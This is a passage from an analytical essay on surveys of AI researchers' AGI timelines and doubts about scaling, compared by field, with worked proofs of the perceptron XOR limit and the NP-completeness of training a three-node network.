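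Some of the strongest critics refused to answer, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the theory conference, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To learn what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom personally pressed 28 of them, chosen at random, and got three answers. The one from the theory conference was 55 years later than that group's median, while the two from the group of most-cited authors came out 25 years earlier than theirs. The claim predicts this pattern, but three people are far too few to establish it. Müller and Bostrom concluded only that they had found no support for the worry that non-respondents in general expected HLMI later.

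### Preferred methods and fields of research

The same survey also provides an indirect test of whether people who favor symbolic AI expect HLMI at a different time. Before giving dates, respondents chose from a list any number of research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. About 40% chose artificial neural networks and 21% chose logic-based systems. Müller and Bostrom wanted to know whether the approaches people favored were related to when they expected HLMI, and they found no relevant correlation.

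This is weak evidence against a simple link between sympathy for symbolic methods and long timelines. The survey's published results include no figures for the correlations, and someone can consider logic promising without having worked on it. Some respondents may also have misread the question. About 30 ticked the option that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven answered "never" for the 50% mark. At least 23 people must therefore have either skipped the question about dates or given a year for HLMI despite answering that no method would contribute to it.

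In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers, whose answers can be compared by field within machine learning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* later drew its list of objections to AI safety from 42 of the transcripts. Gates found 92 of the researchers through submissions to two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Most worked in universities, and 38 were doctoral students. Gates described the progress of deep learning up to GPT-3, an early large language model, and asked whether AI would ever become general enough to replace all current human jobs, either by further scaling or after a change of paradigm. Gates then asked those who said yes when they expected this to happen.

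Three quarters of participants said at some point in the conversation that general intelligence would arrive. Some gave several answers, so comparisons between fields use one answer per person. Anyone who ever gave a wide range is counted as "wide range", and everyone else is counted under the earliest period they mentioned.

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 19 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 24 |
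| In more than 200 years | 9 |
| A very wide range | 20 |
| It won't happen | 21 |
| No usable answer | 4 |

The analysis labeled each person's field twice, once from their own description in the interview and once from websites and Google Scholar profiles. The two sets of labels agreed poorly. Among people who answered a later question, 10 counted as deep learning researchers by their own description and 25 by the online sources. Each method labeled 16 people as theorists, but they may not have been the same people.

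According to the interview labels, theorists were somewhat more likely than others to give a wide range. About 22% of everyone with a usable answer did so. That rate would mean three or four people in a group of 16, so two extra theorists would be enough to produce a visible difference. A wide range also expresses uncertainty rather than skepticism, since someone who says "anywhere from 20 to 300 years" leaves open the possibility that AGI is close.

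Whichever set of labels is used, none of the dozen or so interviewees in natural language processing expected AGI within 50 years. About 20% of all interviewees with usable answers did, so a random group of twelve would have about a 6% chance of including none of them. Each set of labels had about twelve fields, so at least one field was likely to have none by chance. Other fields also had none, including optimization, a fairly mathematical field with about 13 people by the profile labels. In deep learning, 7 of 25 people expected AGI within 50 years, only slightly above the overall rate.

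Computer vision researchers were more likely than others to say that AGI would never happen. Based on profile labels, the correlation between working on vision and saying that AGI would happen was −0.33. Vision is mostly applied work, so this does not fit the claim that theorists are more skeptical. The correlation was +0.26 for researchers in applications and data analysis, which does fit the claim. Both results come from a table of at least 350 correlations. By chance alone, a table that size should contain about four correlations as strong as the one for applications, and about half of such tables should contain one as strong as the one for vision.

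Theory is not among the correlations that were significant at the 5% level, under either set of labels. Given the sample size, any correlation in this sample between being a theorist and denying that AGI will ever arrive was therefore weaker than about 0.2. A modest difference could still exist, because 16 theorists are too few to rule one out and inaccurate labels would make it look smaller.

### How wording changes the dates

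Differences between groups are small compared with the effects of question wording. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and gives different respondents different versions of its questions. It defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace (2017) reported in *Some survey results!* that the median respondent in the first wave put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away. Other respondents first considered several specific occupations and then estimated when machines could do all of them, giving a median of 90 years.

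These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations are presumably a subset of all tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Yet the median probability of reaching that point within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

Respondents asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a median of 40 years, while those asked how likely it would be in 40 years gave a median of 30%. Grace found that people consistently give later forecasts when asked for a probability by a fixed year than when asked for the year that matches a fixed probability.

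*Forecasting AI Progress*, by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports the same effect in a late 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities had timelines 57% shorter than those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Overall, respondents forecast a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060, with HLMI defined as machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

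Zhang and colleagues found that, in a model with only demographic factors, researchers with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America. Grace had reported a similar difference in the 2016 data, with aggregate forecasts of 30 years for Asia and 74 for North America. When Zhang and colleagues added features of the survey to their model, the survey's wording was the only significant predictor.

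The share of people who answer "never" depends heavily on the question too. Müller and Bostrom obtained the results of a 2006 poll at a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research. Of 123 respondents, 41% said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a much higher standard than being able to do most professions. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive, and 25% of the 80 who replied said never. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, his question was ambiguous and offered only four answers, which makes it hard to compare with other surveys.

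A comparison between theorists and practitioners is therefore valid only if both groups answered the same question. The theory conference respondents and the most-cited authors received the same questionnaire, so the two-year difference between their medians is a valid comparison. If theorists' dates came from one survey and practitioners' from another, the dates could differ by 50 years even if the two groups agreed.

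### Conferences and employers

The largest group in Müller and Bostrom's survey came from AGI conferences, so Toby Walsh conjectured in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that other experts would be more cautious. In early 2017 he asked the same question of 200 authors from two broad AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and 101 robotics experts. He also invited readers of a news article about a poker-playing program to answer, and 548 did.

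| Group | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

If theorists were simply more skeptical than practitioners, robotics experts, who build physical machines, should be less skeptical than AI authors in general. Their median date for a 50% chance of general intelligence was instead four years later, though Walsh found little difference between the two groups. Robotics may be a special case, because its researchers see the limits of AI every day, for example when robots drop things. If so, practical experience can also make researchers more cautious.

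Walsh's AI authors had published at AAAI and IJCAI, which accept work on logic and planning as well as machine learning, so they probably include more people from the symbolic tradition than NeurIPS or ICML authors do. Machine learning researchers in the 2016 survey by AI Impacts gave a median of 2057 for a 50% chance. Their definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas Walsh's required them only to do most professions as well as a typical person. Walsh's respondents should have given an earlier date for this easier milestone, but their median was four years later.

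This four-year difference is weak evidence of greater skepticism at the conferences with a stronger symbolic tradition, because the two surveys differed in more than their respondents. Walsh offered a short list of dates and estimated the median by interpolating between them, while the other survey let people supply their own numbers. Wording affected the answers even within a single survey, so these differences in method could easily explain a gap of four years.

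Later waves of the AI Impacts series might have helped, because the survey expanded from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023, including AAAI and IJCAI. If authors from the added venues were much more skeptical, including them should have moved the combined forecast later, but it moved 12 years earlier. However, ChatGPT came out between the two waves, so a general change of opinion could have hidden a difference between venues.

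Employer is also a weak proxy for theoretical orientation, because universities employ many people who train neural networks as well as theorists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked people to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. He defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Academics averaged 3.18, industry engineers and researchers 2.93, and AI safety researchers 1.86.

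The gap between academics and people in industry is in the direction the claim implies, but it is tiny, at 0.25. Although 111 people took part, the published percentages correspond to 57 academics and 14 people in industry. With the overall standard deviation of 1.31, the standard error of the gap is about 0.39, which is larger than the gap.

The statement also combines two opinions, that AGI is far away and that it isn't worth worrying about. People in industry agreed more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, with averages of 3.57 and 3.27. This would tend to raise their agreement with the statement about worry even if they expected AGI sooner, so the difference in timelines could be a little larger than the difference in ratings. The safety researchers' low score can't be generalized to practitioners, since Field recruited most of these researchers through a fellowship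 on AI safety.

In the 2022 interviews, academics also tended to make up a larger share of people with longer timelines, although the pattern was noisy and did not extend to those who said that AGI would never happen. Large surveys may miss some of the difference because of who receives them. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio about the latest AI Impacts survey, says that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the sample came. Respondents to the 2019 survey were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia.

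The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a wider panel, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting other events, also gave 80% and put the year at 2047. Under the survey's strict definition, AGI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labor.

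Those results pool all the experts, so they would not show a difference between theorists and practitioners. In Walsh's 2017 survey, newspaper readers expected HLMI more than 20 years before the experts did. In the 2026 panel, the general public expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks in 2037, seven years after the experts' date of 2030. The questions differ, and readers of an article about AI may be enthusiasts. Still, people outside AI research have sometimes been more skeptical than experts and sometimes less.

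### How quickly the dates have moved

The AI Impacts series shows how fast forecasts like those above can go out of date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 wave, which had 2,778 respondents. The next wave dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. The organizers invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580. Portfolio gives the dates for a 50% chance of HLMI in all four waves.

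| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

In the latest wave, the date for automating every occupation was still 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. Respondents had become much less skeptical by one measure, but the wording of the question still affected their answers.

The estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. The 2016 answers give 2061 in this series, 2057 as a simple median of one version of the question, and 2058 by the different method that Zhang and colleagues used. A difference of two or four years between groups is no larger than the four-year spread among these estimates.

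Part of the change in estimates may reflect people's tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes evidence of this tendency from a limited set of past predictions. The latest two waves fall within that range, but the earlier two lie well beyond it, so the tendency cannot explain the whole series.

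Each wave surveyed a different sample, but in 2019 Zhang and colleagues resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey. The respondents' combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, whereas the later trend was toward earlier dates. The change was not statistically significant.

Even recent forecasts may lag behind the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

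A small poll from October 2026 suggests that many researchers no longer expect AGI to be decades away. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes the poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers. About 22% said that AGI already existed, another 44% expected it within five years, and 4% said it was impossible. The poll defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is easier to meet than most definitions of HLMI. The sample is too small and too loosely described to be treated as representative of the field.

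Comparing a group surveyed before 2023 with one surveyed later would mix the effect of orientation with the effect of time. The combined forecast moved by 12 years between the 2022 and 2023 waves alone, six times the difference between the medians of the theory conference in Thessaloniki and the most-cited authors. Müller and Bostrom suggested repeating their questionnaire, but no one seems to have surveyed the conference participants again.

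## Surveys by field on scaling and symbolic methods

To find out who doubts deep learning itself, survey organizers have to ask whether scaling would be enough, or what a system would need besides neural networks. Several groups have asked such questions since 2022, mostly of people who work on AI or language.

### How common doubt about scaling is

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research and received 475 responses. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. A fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up existing AI systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered current AI approaches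 in general, not only the language models mentioned in that headline.

The 76% covers everyone who answered, so it shows that doubt about sufficiency was common in this community, but not whether it was more common among theorists than engineers. AAAI's summaries of the answers on reasoning, ethics and embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies) also give no breakdown by field.

The result might have been different at another society, because AAAI's community probably includes more symbolic researchers than the group that publishes at NeurIPS. The panel behind the report worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so "current approaches" meant the methods of that period, and the same answer today would be about different systems.

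Many of these doubters may still expect AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers conducted in June and July 2024. About 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and 25% took neither side. If this 51% and the 76% both held in a single population, at least 27% would believe both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce it. That figure is only a rough guide, because the samples differed and the 2026 paper left AGI undefined. Researchers could also consider AGI inevitable but expect it to take a very long time.

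In the same survey, 7% of respondents in firms named hype as their single greatest worry about AI, compared with 4% in other sectors. Respondents who did not think AGI inevitable also named hype more often than those who did (10% against 2%). This is evidence against the claim that working for a company simply makes researchers more confident about AI, because fewer of them should then worry about hype. It is only slight evidence, since a person can worry about exaggerated advertising and still expect AGI, and firms employ theorists too.

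### How much symbolic AI reasoning needs

AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, including the 24.8% who said at least three quarters. The other 38.2% said a quarter or less.

Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and slightly over 55%, or about 260 people, chose reasoning. The 61.8% therefore represents about 160 people, or a third of the full sample. Nobody knows what the rest would have answered. The Decoder nevertheless attributes the view to over 60 percent of researchers, and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* says most members thought a lot of symbolic AI would be necessary.

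About 79% of the people who answered the part on reasoning called the topic relevant to their own research, and 44.7% called it very relevant. Their answers may overstate how important the field as a whole considers reasoning, because people who study a subject tend to think it important. AAAI warns about this kind of self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI. Only 31% of respondents answered that part, and of those, 74% said the topic was at least somewhat relevant to their research and 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of the field.

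About 55 of the 260 people did not call reasoning relevant to their research. The percentage of reasoning researchers who put the symbolic share at half or more must therefore lie between 52% (if all 55 of the others did so too) and 78% (if none did). So a majority of the reasoning researchers who answered favored a large symbolic share, but the proportion of people outside that specialty who agreed could be anywhere from none to all.

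Reasoning research is also a broader category than symbolic AI, since many people now study how language models reason. The report distinguishes sound formal reasoning, which guarantees a correct conclusion from correct premises, from the plausible reasoning of language models, which does not. Asked which properties a process must have to count as reasoning, only 37.4% of respondents chose guaranteed correctness and 23.7% the use of a formal system and solver. The panel thought researchers might need to hear more about the successes of formal methods.

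If the same people answered these questions, at least 38% of them wanted a symbolic share of half or more without thinking that reasoning requires a formal solver, and at least 24% wanted such a share without requiring guaranteed correctness. Many supporters of symbolic methods in this group therefore do not hold AI to the standard of a proof, although the claim about theorists tends to combine the two attitudes. They may want symbols for another reason, such as to inspect a system's steps. About 72% of respondents rated explainability and verifiability as very important, and 77% said the same of integrating learning with reasoning.

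The question is hard to interpret because a percentage of techniques has no obvious unit. Suppose a language model writes a short program, runs it and reports the result. Nearly all of the computation takes place in the neural network, but the program does all of the exact arithmetic. One respondent could call this system 5% symbolic and another could call it 50%, even if they agreed about how it works. Someone could also count the system as an example of scaling, since engineers now routinely connect language models to other software.

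A separate question avoided the problem of units. Scientific American reports that the association asked whether neural networks alone would be enough to match or surpass human intelligence, and that the vast majority said no. This is a stronger doubt than the one about scaling, because someone who expects a new training scheme like LeCun's to work should answer "unlikely" to the scaling question but "yes" to this one.

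### Differences between fields

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer et al., 2025) compared fields directly, although its subject was intelligence and not AGI. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers completed its questionnaire. Højer and colleagues recruited them through social media, research groups and mailing lists for machine learning, linguistics, neuroscience and cognitive science. About 240 worked or studied in academia and 59 worked in industry, with some counted in both.

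Overall, about 29% agreed that current systems based on LLMs are intelligent, and 71% disagreed. The answers varied considerably by field.

| Primary field | Agreed that current systems are intelligent |
|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction (8 people) | 60% |
| Cognitive science | about 45% |
| Computational social science | about 45% |
| All respondents | about 29% |
| Artificial intelligence | about 27% |
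| Computational linguistics | about 14% |

The fields in the table don't divide neatly into theoretical and practical ones. About 86% of computational linguists disagreed, and they often work with explicit theories of grammar, which fits the claim that theoretical orientation predicts skepticism. Cognitive scientists also build theories of the mind, yet they were more willing than AI researchers to call the systems intelligent. The respondents who named AI as their field include both people who prove theorems and people who train models, and these two groups could differ in ways that their combined figure doesn't show.

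To measure the overall association between field and answer, Højer and colleagues used Cramér's V. It is 0 if every field gives the same mixture of answers, and 1 if knowing a person's field is enough to know their answer. The formula is

V = √[χ² / (n × (k − 1))]

Here n is the number of respondents, and k is the number of fields or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. χ² (chi-squared) adds up how far the count for each combination of field and answer lies from the count expected if all fields answered alike. In the survey, V was 0.270, and the probability that chance alone would produce so strong an association was about 0.001.

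A V of 0.270 is modest, and part of it comes from having many small groups. When a field has few people, its answers will differ from the average by chance, and V counts every deviation as association. The questionnaire offered 15 options for field and four possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". If the calculation kept all of them separate, 300 people whose field had no influence on their answers would still produce a V of about 0.22, and a standard correction would reduce 0.270 to about 0.16. Field probably affects these answers, but it predicts an individual's answer poorly.

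Fields may differ in this way because some demand more of intelligence and so find it in fewer systems. Højer and colleagues tested part of this idea by asking people which criteria on a list were relevant to intelligence. About 86% chose generalization, 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning, which the questionnaire defined as logical inference. The choices did not differ significantly between fields, so a different choice of criteria doesn't seem to explain why computational linguists doubt LLMs. They may still apply the same criteria more strictly, which the survey didn't measure because respondents could only mark each criterion as relevant or leave it blank.

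More than half of all respondents thought that current systems lacked each of the three main criteria, with reasoning the highest at 59%. Only 32% thought that the systems lacked the ability to solve problems in a familiar domain. These answers resemble the distinction that formal researchers often draw between good performance and sound inference, but people from many fields gave them.

The researchers then asked whether future systems based on similar technology would meet a person's criteria for intelligence if current systems did not, a question closer to the dispute over scaling. About 40% agreed and 60% disagreed. Only 16% strongly disagreed, compared with 31% when asked about current systems. Højer and colleagues note that some people may simply have been unwilling to commit to a prediction.

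Answers to this question did not differ significantly between fields or other demographic groups. If computational linguists doubted current systems because they believed the whole approach was limited, they should have been unusually doubtful about future systems too. The lack of a significant difference is some evidence that fields disagree more about current systems than about future ones.

It is weak evidence, however, because the groups were small. About 300 people in 15 fields is an average of 20 per field. If 40% of a field's members believe in future systems, the figure from a random sample of 20 has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so two such fields could differ by 20 points without the difference being statistically significant. The wording also adds some noise, because people who already considered LLMs intelligent had to answer a question that began by supposing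 they did not.

### Career stage and research goals

Career stage also affected judgments of current systems, though less strongly (V = 0.164). About 77% of senior researchers disagreed that the systems are intelligent, while about 48% of postdoctoral researchers and 56% of students agreed.

Højer and colleagues don't specify whether the 56% figure for students describes research students or bachelor's and master's students, which were separate categories in their survey. The figure may also come from a small group. Because the overall figure was 29%, students and postdoctoral researchers together can have made up only about a fifth to a quarter of the sample if junior staff answered like senior researchers. The skepticism of senior researchers is therefore the more reliable finding.

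Seniority is therefore another possible confounder. If 70% of theorists but 40% of practitioners were senior, and the rest were students, these rates of skepticism would make about 67% of the theorists skeptical, compared with 57% of the practitioners, even if orientation had no effect.

Research goals may describe a person's work better than the name of their field. Respondents could choose more than one goal. About 73% wanted to add to scientific knowledge, 58% to create technology with practical uses, 22% to document or criticize the effects of technology on society, and 16% to create technology that met their own notion of intelligence.

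Respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely to call current systems intelligent (V = 0.208) and to expect future systems to be intelligent (V = 0.216). Those who studied technology and society were more likely to strongly disagree with both views. Højer and colleagues report no comparable effect for respondents who wanted to create useful technology, which is the closest of the four goals to applied practice, or for those who wanted to add to scientific knowledge.

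This pattern suggests that ambition to build intelligent machines matters more than a practical outlook. The same distinction may explain why respondents at the AGI conferences gave earlier dates than other groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The influence could also run the other way, because someone who thinks LLMs are nearly intelligent has a good reason to try to build intelligent machines. This ambition is separate from theoretical orientation. A person can try to create intelligence by proving theorems about learning, and many engineers who build search engines or translation software have no interest in general intelligence.

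The survey probably attracted people interested in intelligence, and Højer and colleagues think 16% may overstate the share of researchers who want to create it. Many people also quit after the opening background questions, and those who dislike vague terms may have been more likely to quit.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

In the 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, 17% of respondents agreed that larger versions of established techniques, given the computation and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. This question was more precise than those in the later surveys.

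The question about scaling was easy to disagree with, because anyone who could think of one important problem that scaling would leave unsolved had a reason to say no. The questions about alternatives were easier to agree with, since they asked only whether a method would be necessary for some important problems. About half of respondents considered linguistic structure necessary in this sense, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts, a category whose examples included symbolic systems. Support for built-in symbolic components was therefore much less common than doubt about scaling, even though the wording favored the alternatives.

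Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree with each statement. The average guess for the statement on scaling was 47%, while 17% actually agreed. This was the largest error in the survey. But respondents underestimated support for the statements on linguistic structure and expert-designed assumptions, by 12 to 19 points.

These wrong guesses can make theorists seem unusually doubtful. In 2022, a theorist who doubted scaling would have agreed with the large majority of language researchers, who mostly did empirical work. Someone who assumes that half of applied researchers believe in scaling will instead see that theorist's doubt as evidence of a divide between theory and practice. Enthusiasts for scaling may have published more visible results or posted more often, making their view look more popular than it was. Most respondents used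 Twitter, and 37% had heard of the survey there.

Some of the hostility to scaling also had little to do with whether it would work. About 72% of respondents thought the field focused too much on scale. This opinion correlated with the belief that private firms had too much influence (0.43, the strongest correlation between questions from different parts of the survey) and with concern about the carbon footprint of large models (0.38). A researcher can hold all three opinions and still expect larger models to succeed. A survey that measured skepticism by asking whether people dislike the emphasis on scale would therefore partly measure their opinion of technology companies.

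A principal component analysis by Michael and colleagues also supports the view that these researchers did not form two camps. This method finds the combinations of answers that vary most from person to person. The combination that varied most, labeled "Scaling Maximalism", accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in the answers and background data.

The survey also asked respondents to select every subfield that described their recent work. The most common were machine learning for NLP (39%), interpretability and analysis (31%) and text generation (28%). The main results do not split answers to the question about scaling by subfield. Each listed subfield had at least 20 respondents, but an estimate based on only 20 people would be very imprecise.

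Michael and colleagues report some differences by gender, sector and country. For example, 65% of women thought linguistic structure was necessary, compared with 42% of men. This gap is larger than most of the differences between groups of researchers discussed so far, so a comparison between fields should also control for gender. Even so, no demographic category correlated more strongly than 0.25 with any answer, and Michael and colleagues concluded that people varied more within such groups than between them.

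### What experts think is missing

Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts for *Deep Limitations?* (2021) to learn what doubters believe deep learning cannot do, which percentages don't show. She compiled 40 limitations from the interviews and traced much of the experts' disagreement to five open scientific questions.

Experts disagreed about whether networks learn genuinely abstract representations from data, and whether their ability to generalize to new cases is a reason for optimism. They also disagreed about whether deep learning could produce compact causal models that explain how an environment works, whether long-term planning would emerge from training in a sufficiently complex environment, and whether a system must act in the real world to learn about it.

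An optimist and a pessimist could accept the same list of 40 limitations and still disagree about AGI. The optimist might expect planning to emerge from more training in richer environments, while the pessimist might think someone has to design it. Their disagreement is largely about whether deep learning is sufficient for AGI.

Cremer's questions are partly empirical, so experiments could eventually answer them. Theorists might have distinctive opinions on some of them, such as generalization, a central topic of learning theory. However, 25 interviews are too few to compare fields, and they took place before ChatGPT. The interviews help explain the disagreement but cannot show how common each position is.

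### The missing polls of theorists

Like the surveys about dates, these surveys did not sample theoretical computer scientists or verification researchers directly. Some respondents do theoretical work, but the way the organizers recruited people or recorded their fields makes it impossible to identify them.

Højer and colleagues offered respondents 14 named fields, including mathematics and philosophy, but none for theoretical computer science, logic or verification. A complexity theorist would have had to choose mathematics, AI or "other", which also included economists and political scientists. The researchers said they used a statistical test suited to small samples partly because there were so few mathematicians.

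O'Donovan and colleagues had enough respondents to compare much smaller groups. They drew their candidates from people who had written arXiv papers in the categories for AI, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. A logician or verification researcher could be invited only if they had written a paper in one of those four categories, which would favor people who already work with AI. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents' work is highly theoretical, but they don't report those people's answers separately.

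If 76% of practitioners in a future poll doubted that scaling would produce AGI, as in the AAAI survey, the share of theorists who doubted it could be at most 24 points higher. A more realistic figure for theorists might be 86%. A study would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference.

The gap between theorists and practitioners could be larger if practitioners were more confident in scaling than AAAI's respondents. That is plausible for people who train the largest models, because only 19% of the respondents came mainly from corporate research, and some of those may never have trained a large model. If only 40% of the engineers at the leading companies doubted that scaling was enough, theorists could differ from them by as much as 60 points. But most other AI researchers would also differ from these engineers by much of that amount, so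 a study that compared theorists only with the engineers could wrongly conclude that theorists are unusually skeptical.

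## Whether theorems give reason to doubt deep learning

Theorists might also doubt deep learning because they know results that other researchers don't. If a theorem showed that deep learning cannot produce AGI, theorists would be right to be more skeptical, regardless of their training or experience. Several theorems limit what neural networks can do, but each covers a particular kind of network or task, and the systems people build may not meet its assumptions.

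### What a single layer cannot compute

The simplest limit concerns the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t and 0 otherwise, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and t is a threshold. Exclusive-or (XOR) is the function that equals 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. A perceptron that computed it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

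| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the conditions on w₁ and w₂ gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t. This contradicts the last row, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

The proof assumes nothing about data or training, but it holds only for networks without a hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output). A network with two hidden units can compute XOR. One unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, the other outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and the output unit subtracts the second result from the first. A network with n hidden units can compute whether the number of 1s among n inputs is odd.

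Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published broader limits on perceptrons in 1969, and connectionists and symbolic researchers argued about them for decades. These limits apply to single-layer networks, which nobody is using to try to build AGI, so they give no direct reason to doubt modern networks. They leave open how to find good weights for hidden layers.

### Whether training is too hard

By the late 1980s, engineers could train hidden layers by backpropagation, which works out how each weight affects the loss, but training was very slow. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest investigated whether the difficulty was inherent. Their network has n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, and every unit applies a threshold as a perceptron does. The problem is to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network label every training example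 correctly.

They proved that this problem is NP-complete. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for one would make every problem in NP solvable in polynomial time. Most theorists believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

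The proof turns another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into a training problem. In set splitting, the task is to divide items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls entirely within one group. Suppose the items are 1, 2 and 3, and the subsets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Blum and Rivest turn each item into a negative example with a 1 in that item's position and 0s elsewhere. They turn each subset into a positive example with 1s in its members' positions and 0s elsewhere, and add a positive example of all 0s. The positive examples are 000, 110 and 011, and the negative ones are 100, 010 and 001.

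Putting items 1 and 3 in one group and item 2 in the other solves the set-splitting problem and also provides the network's weights. One hidden unit computes −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃, the other computes 3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃, and both have a threshold of −1/2. The negative examples 100 and 001 score −1 on the first unit, and the negative example 010 scores −1 on the second, so each fails to activate one unit. Every positive example scores at least 0 on both units, which activates both. An output unit that requires both hidden units to be active therefore labels every example correctly.

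The translation also works in reverse. Suppose some weights make both hidden units active on exactly the positive examples. Each negative example fails to activate at least one unit, so put its item in that unit's group. Both thresholds must be below 0, because 000 scores 0 and activates both units. If a whole subset were in one group, each of its items would score at or below that unit's negative threshold. The subset's own example scores the sum of these numbers, which is also at or below the threshold, so it would fail to activate the unit even though it is a positive example. Every subset must therefore be split between the two groups.

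The output unit might combine the hidden units differently, but it cannot compute their XOR because it is itself a perceptron. Blum and Rivest rule out the other possibilities by adding three inputs and six examples. A fast algorithm for the training problem would therefore also solve set splitting quickly.

The theorem describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every training method takes more than polynomial time on some sets of examples, but those sets may be rare or unlike any that engineers encounter. Set splitting also has easy cases, such as when every subset on the list has two members. One can then put an item in the first group, its partners in the second, their partners in the first, and continue until the division is complete or a conflict shows that no valid division exists.

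The theorem also fixes the network in advance, whereas an engineer can change it. Blum and Rivest give the example of a network whose output unit computes XOR. Training this network is also NP-complete, but a single perceptron can classify any examples the network can if it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. Linear programming, a standard technique, then finds the perceptron's weights in polynomial time. The perceptron is therefore easier to train than the network, even though it has more inputs and weights. With 100 original inputs, for example, it would also receive 4,950 products.

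Settling for approximate answers does not always avoid the difficulty. Blum and Rivest cite Judd's proof that training can remain NP-complete even if the network has to get only two thirds of the examples right. His proof uses irregular networks that grow with the number of inputs. The exact problem may be even harder than any in NP. Abrahamsen et al. showed in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that deciding whether any weights bring the total error below a given level is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. But engineers only need weights that work well enough on their own data, and they can enlarge the network until ordinary training finds some.

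### Why large networks were expected to overfit

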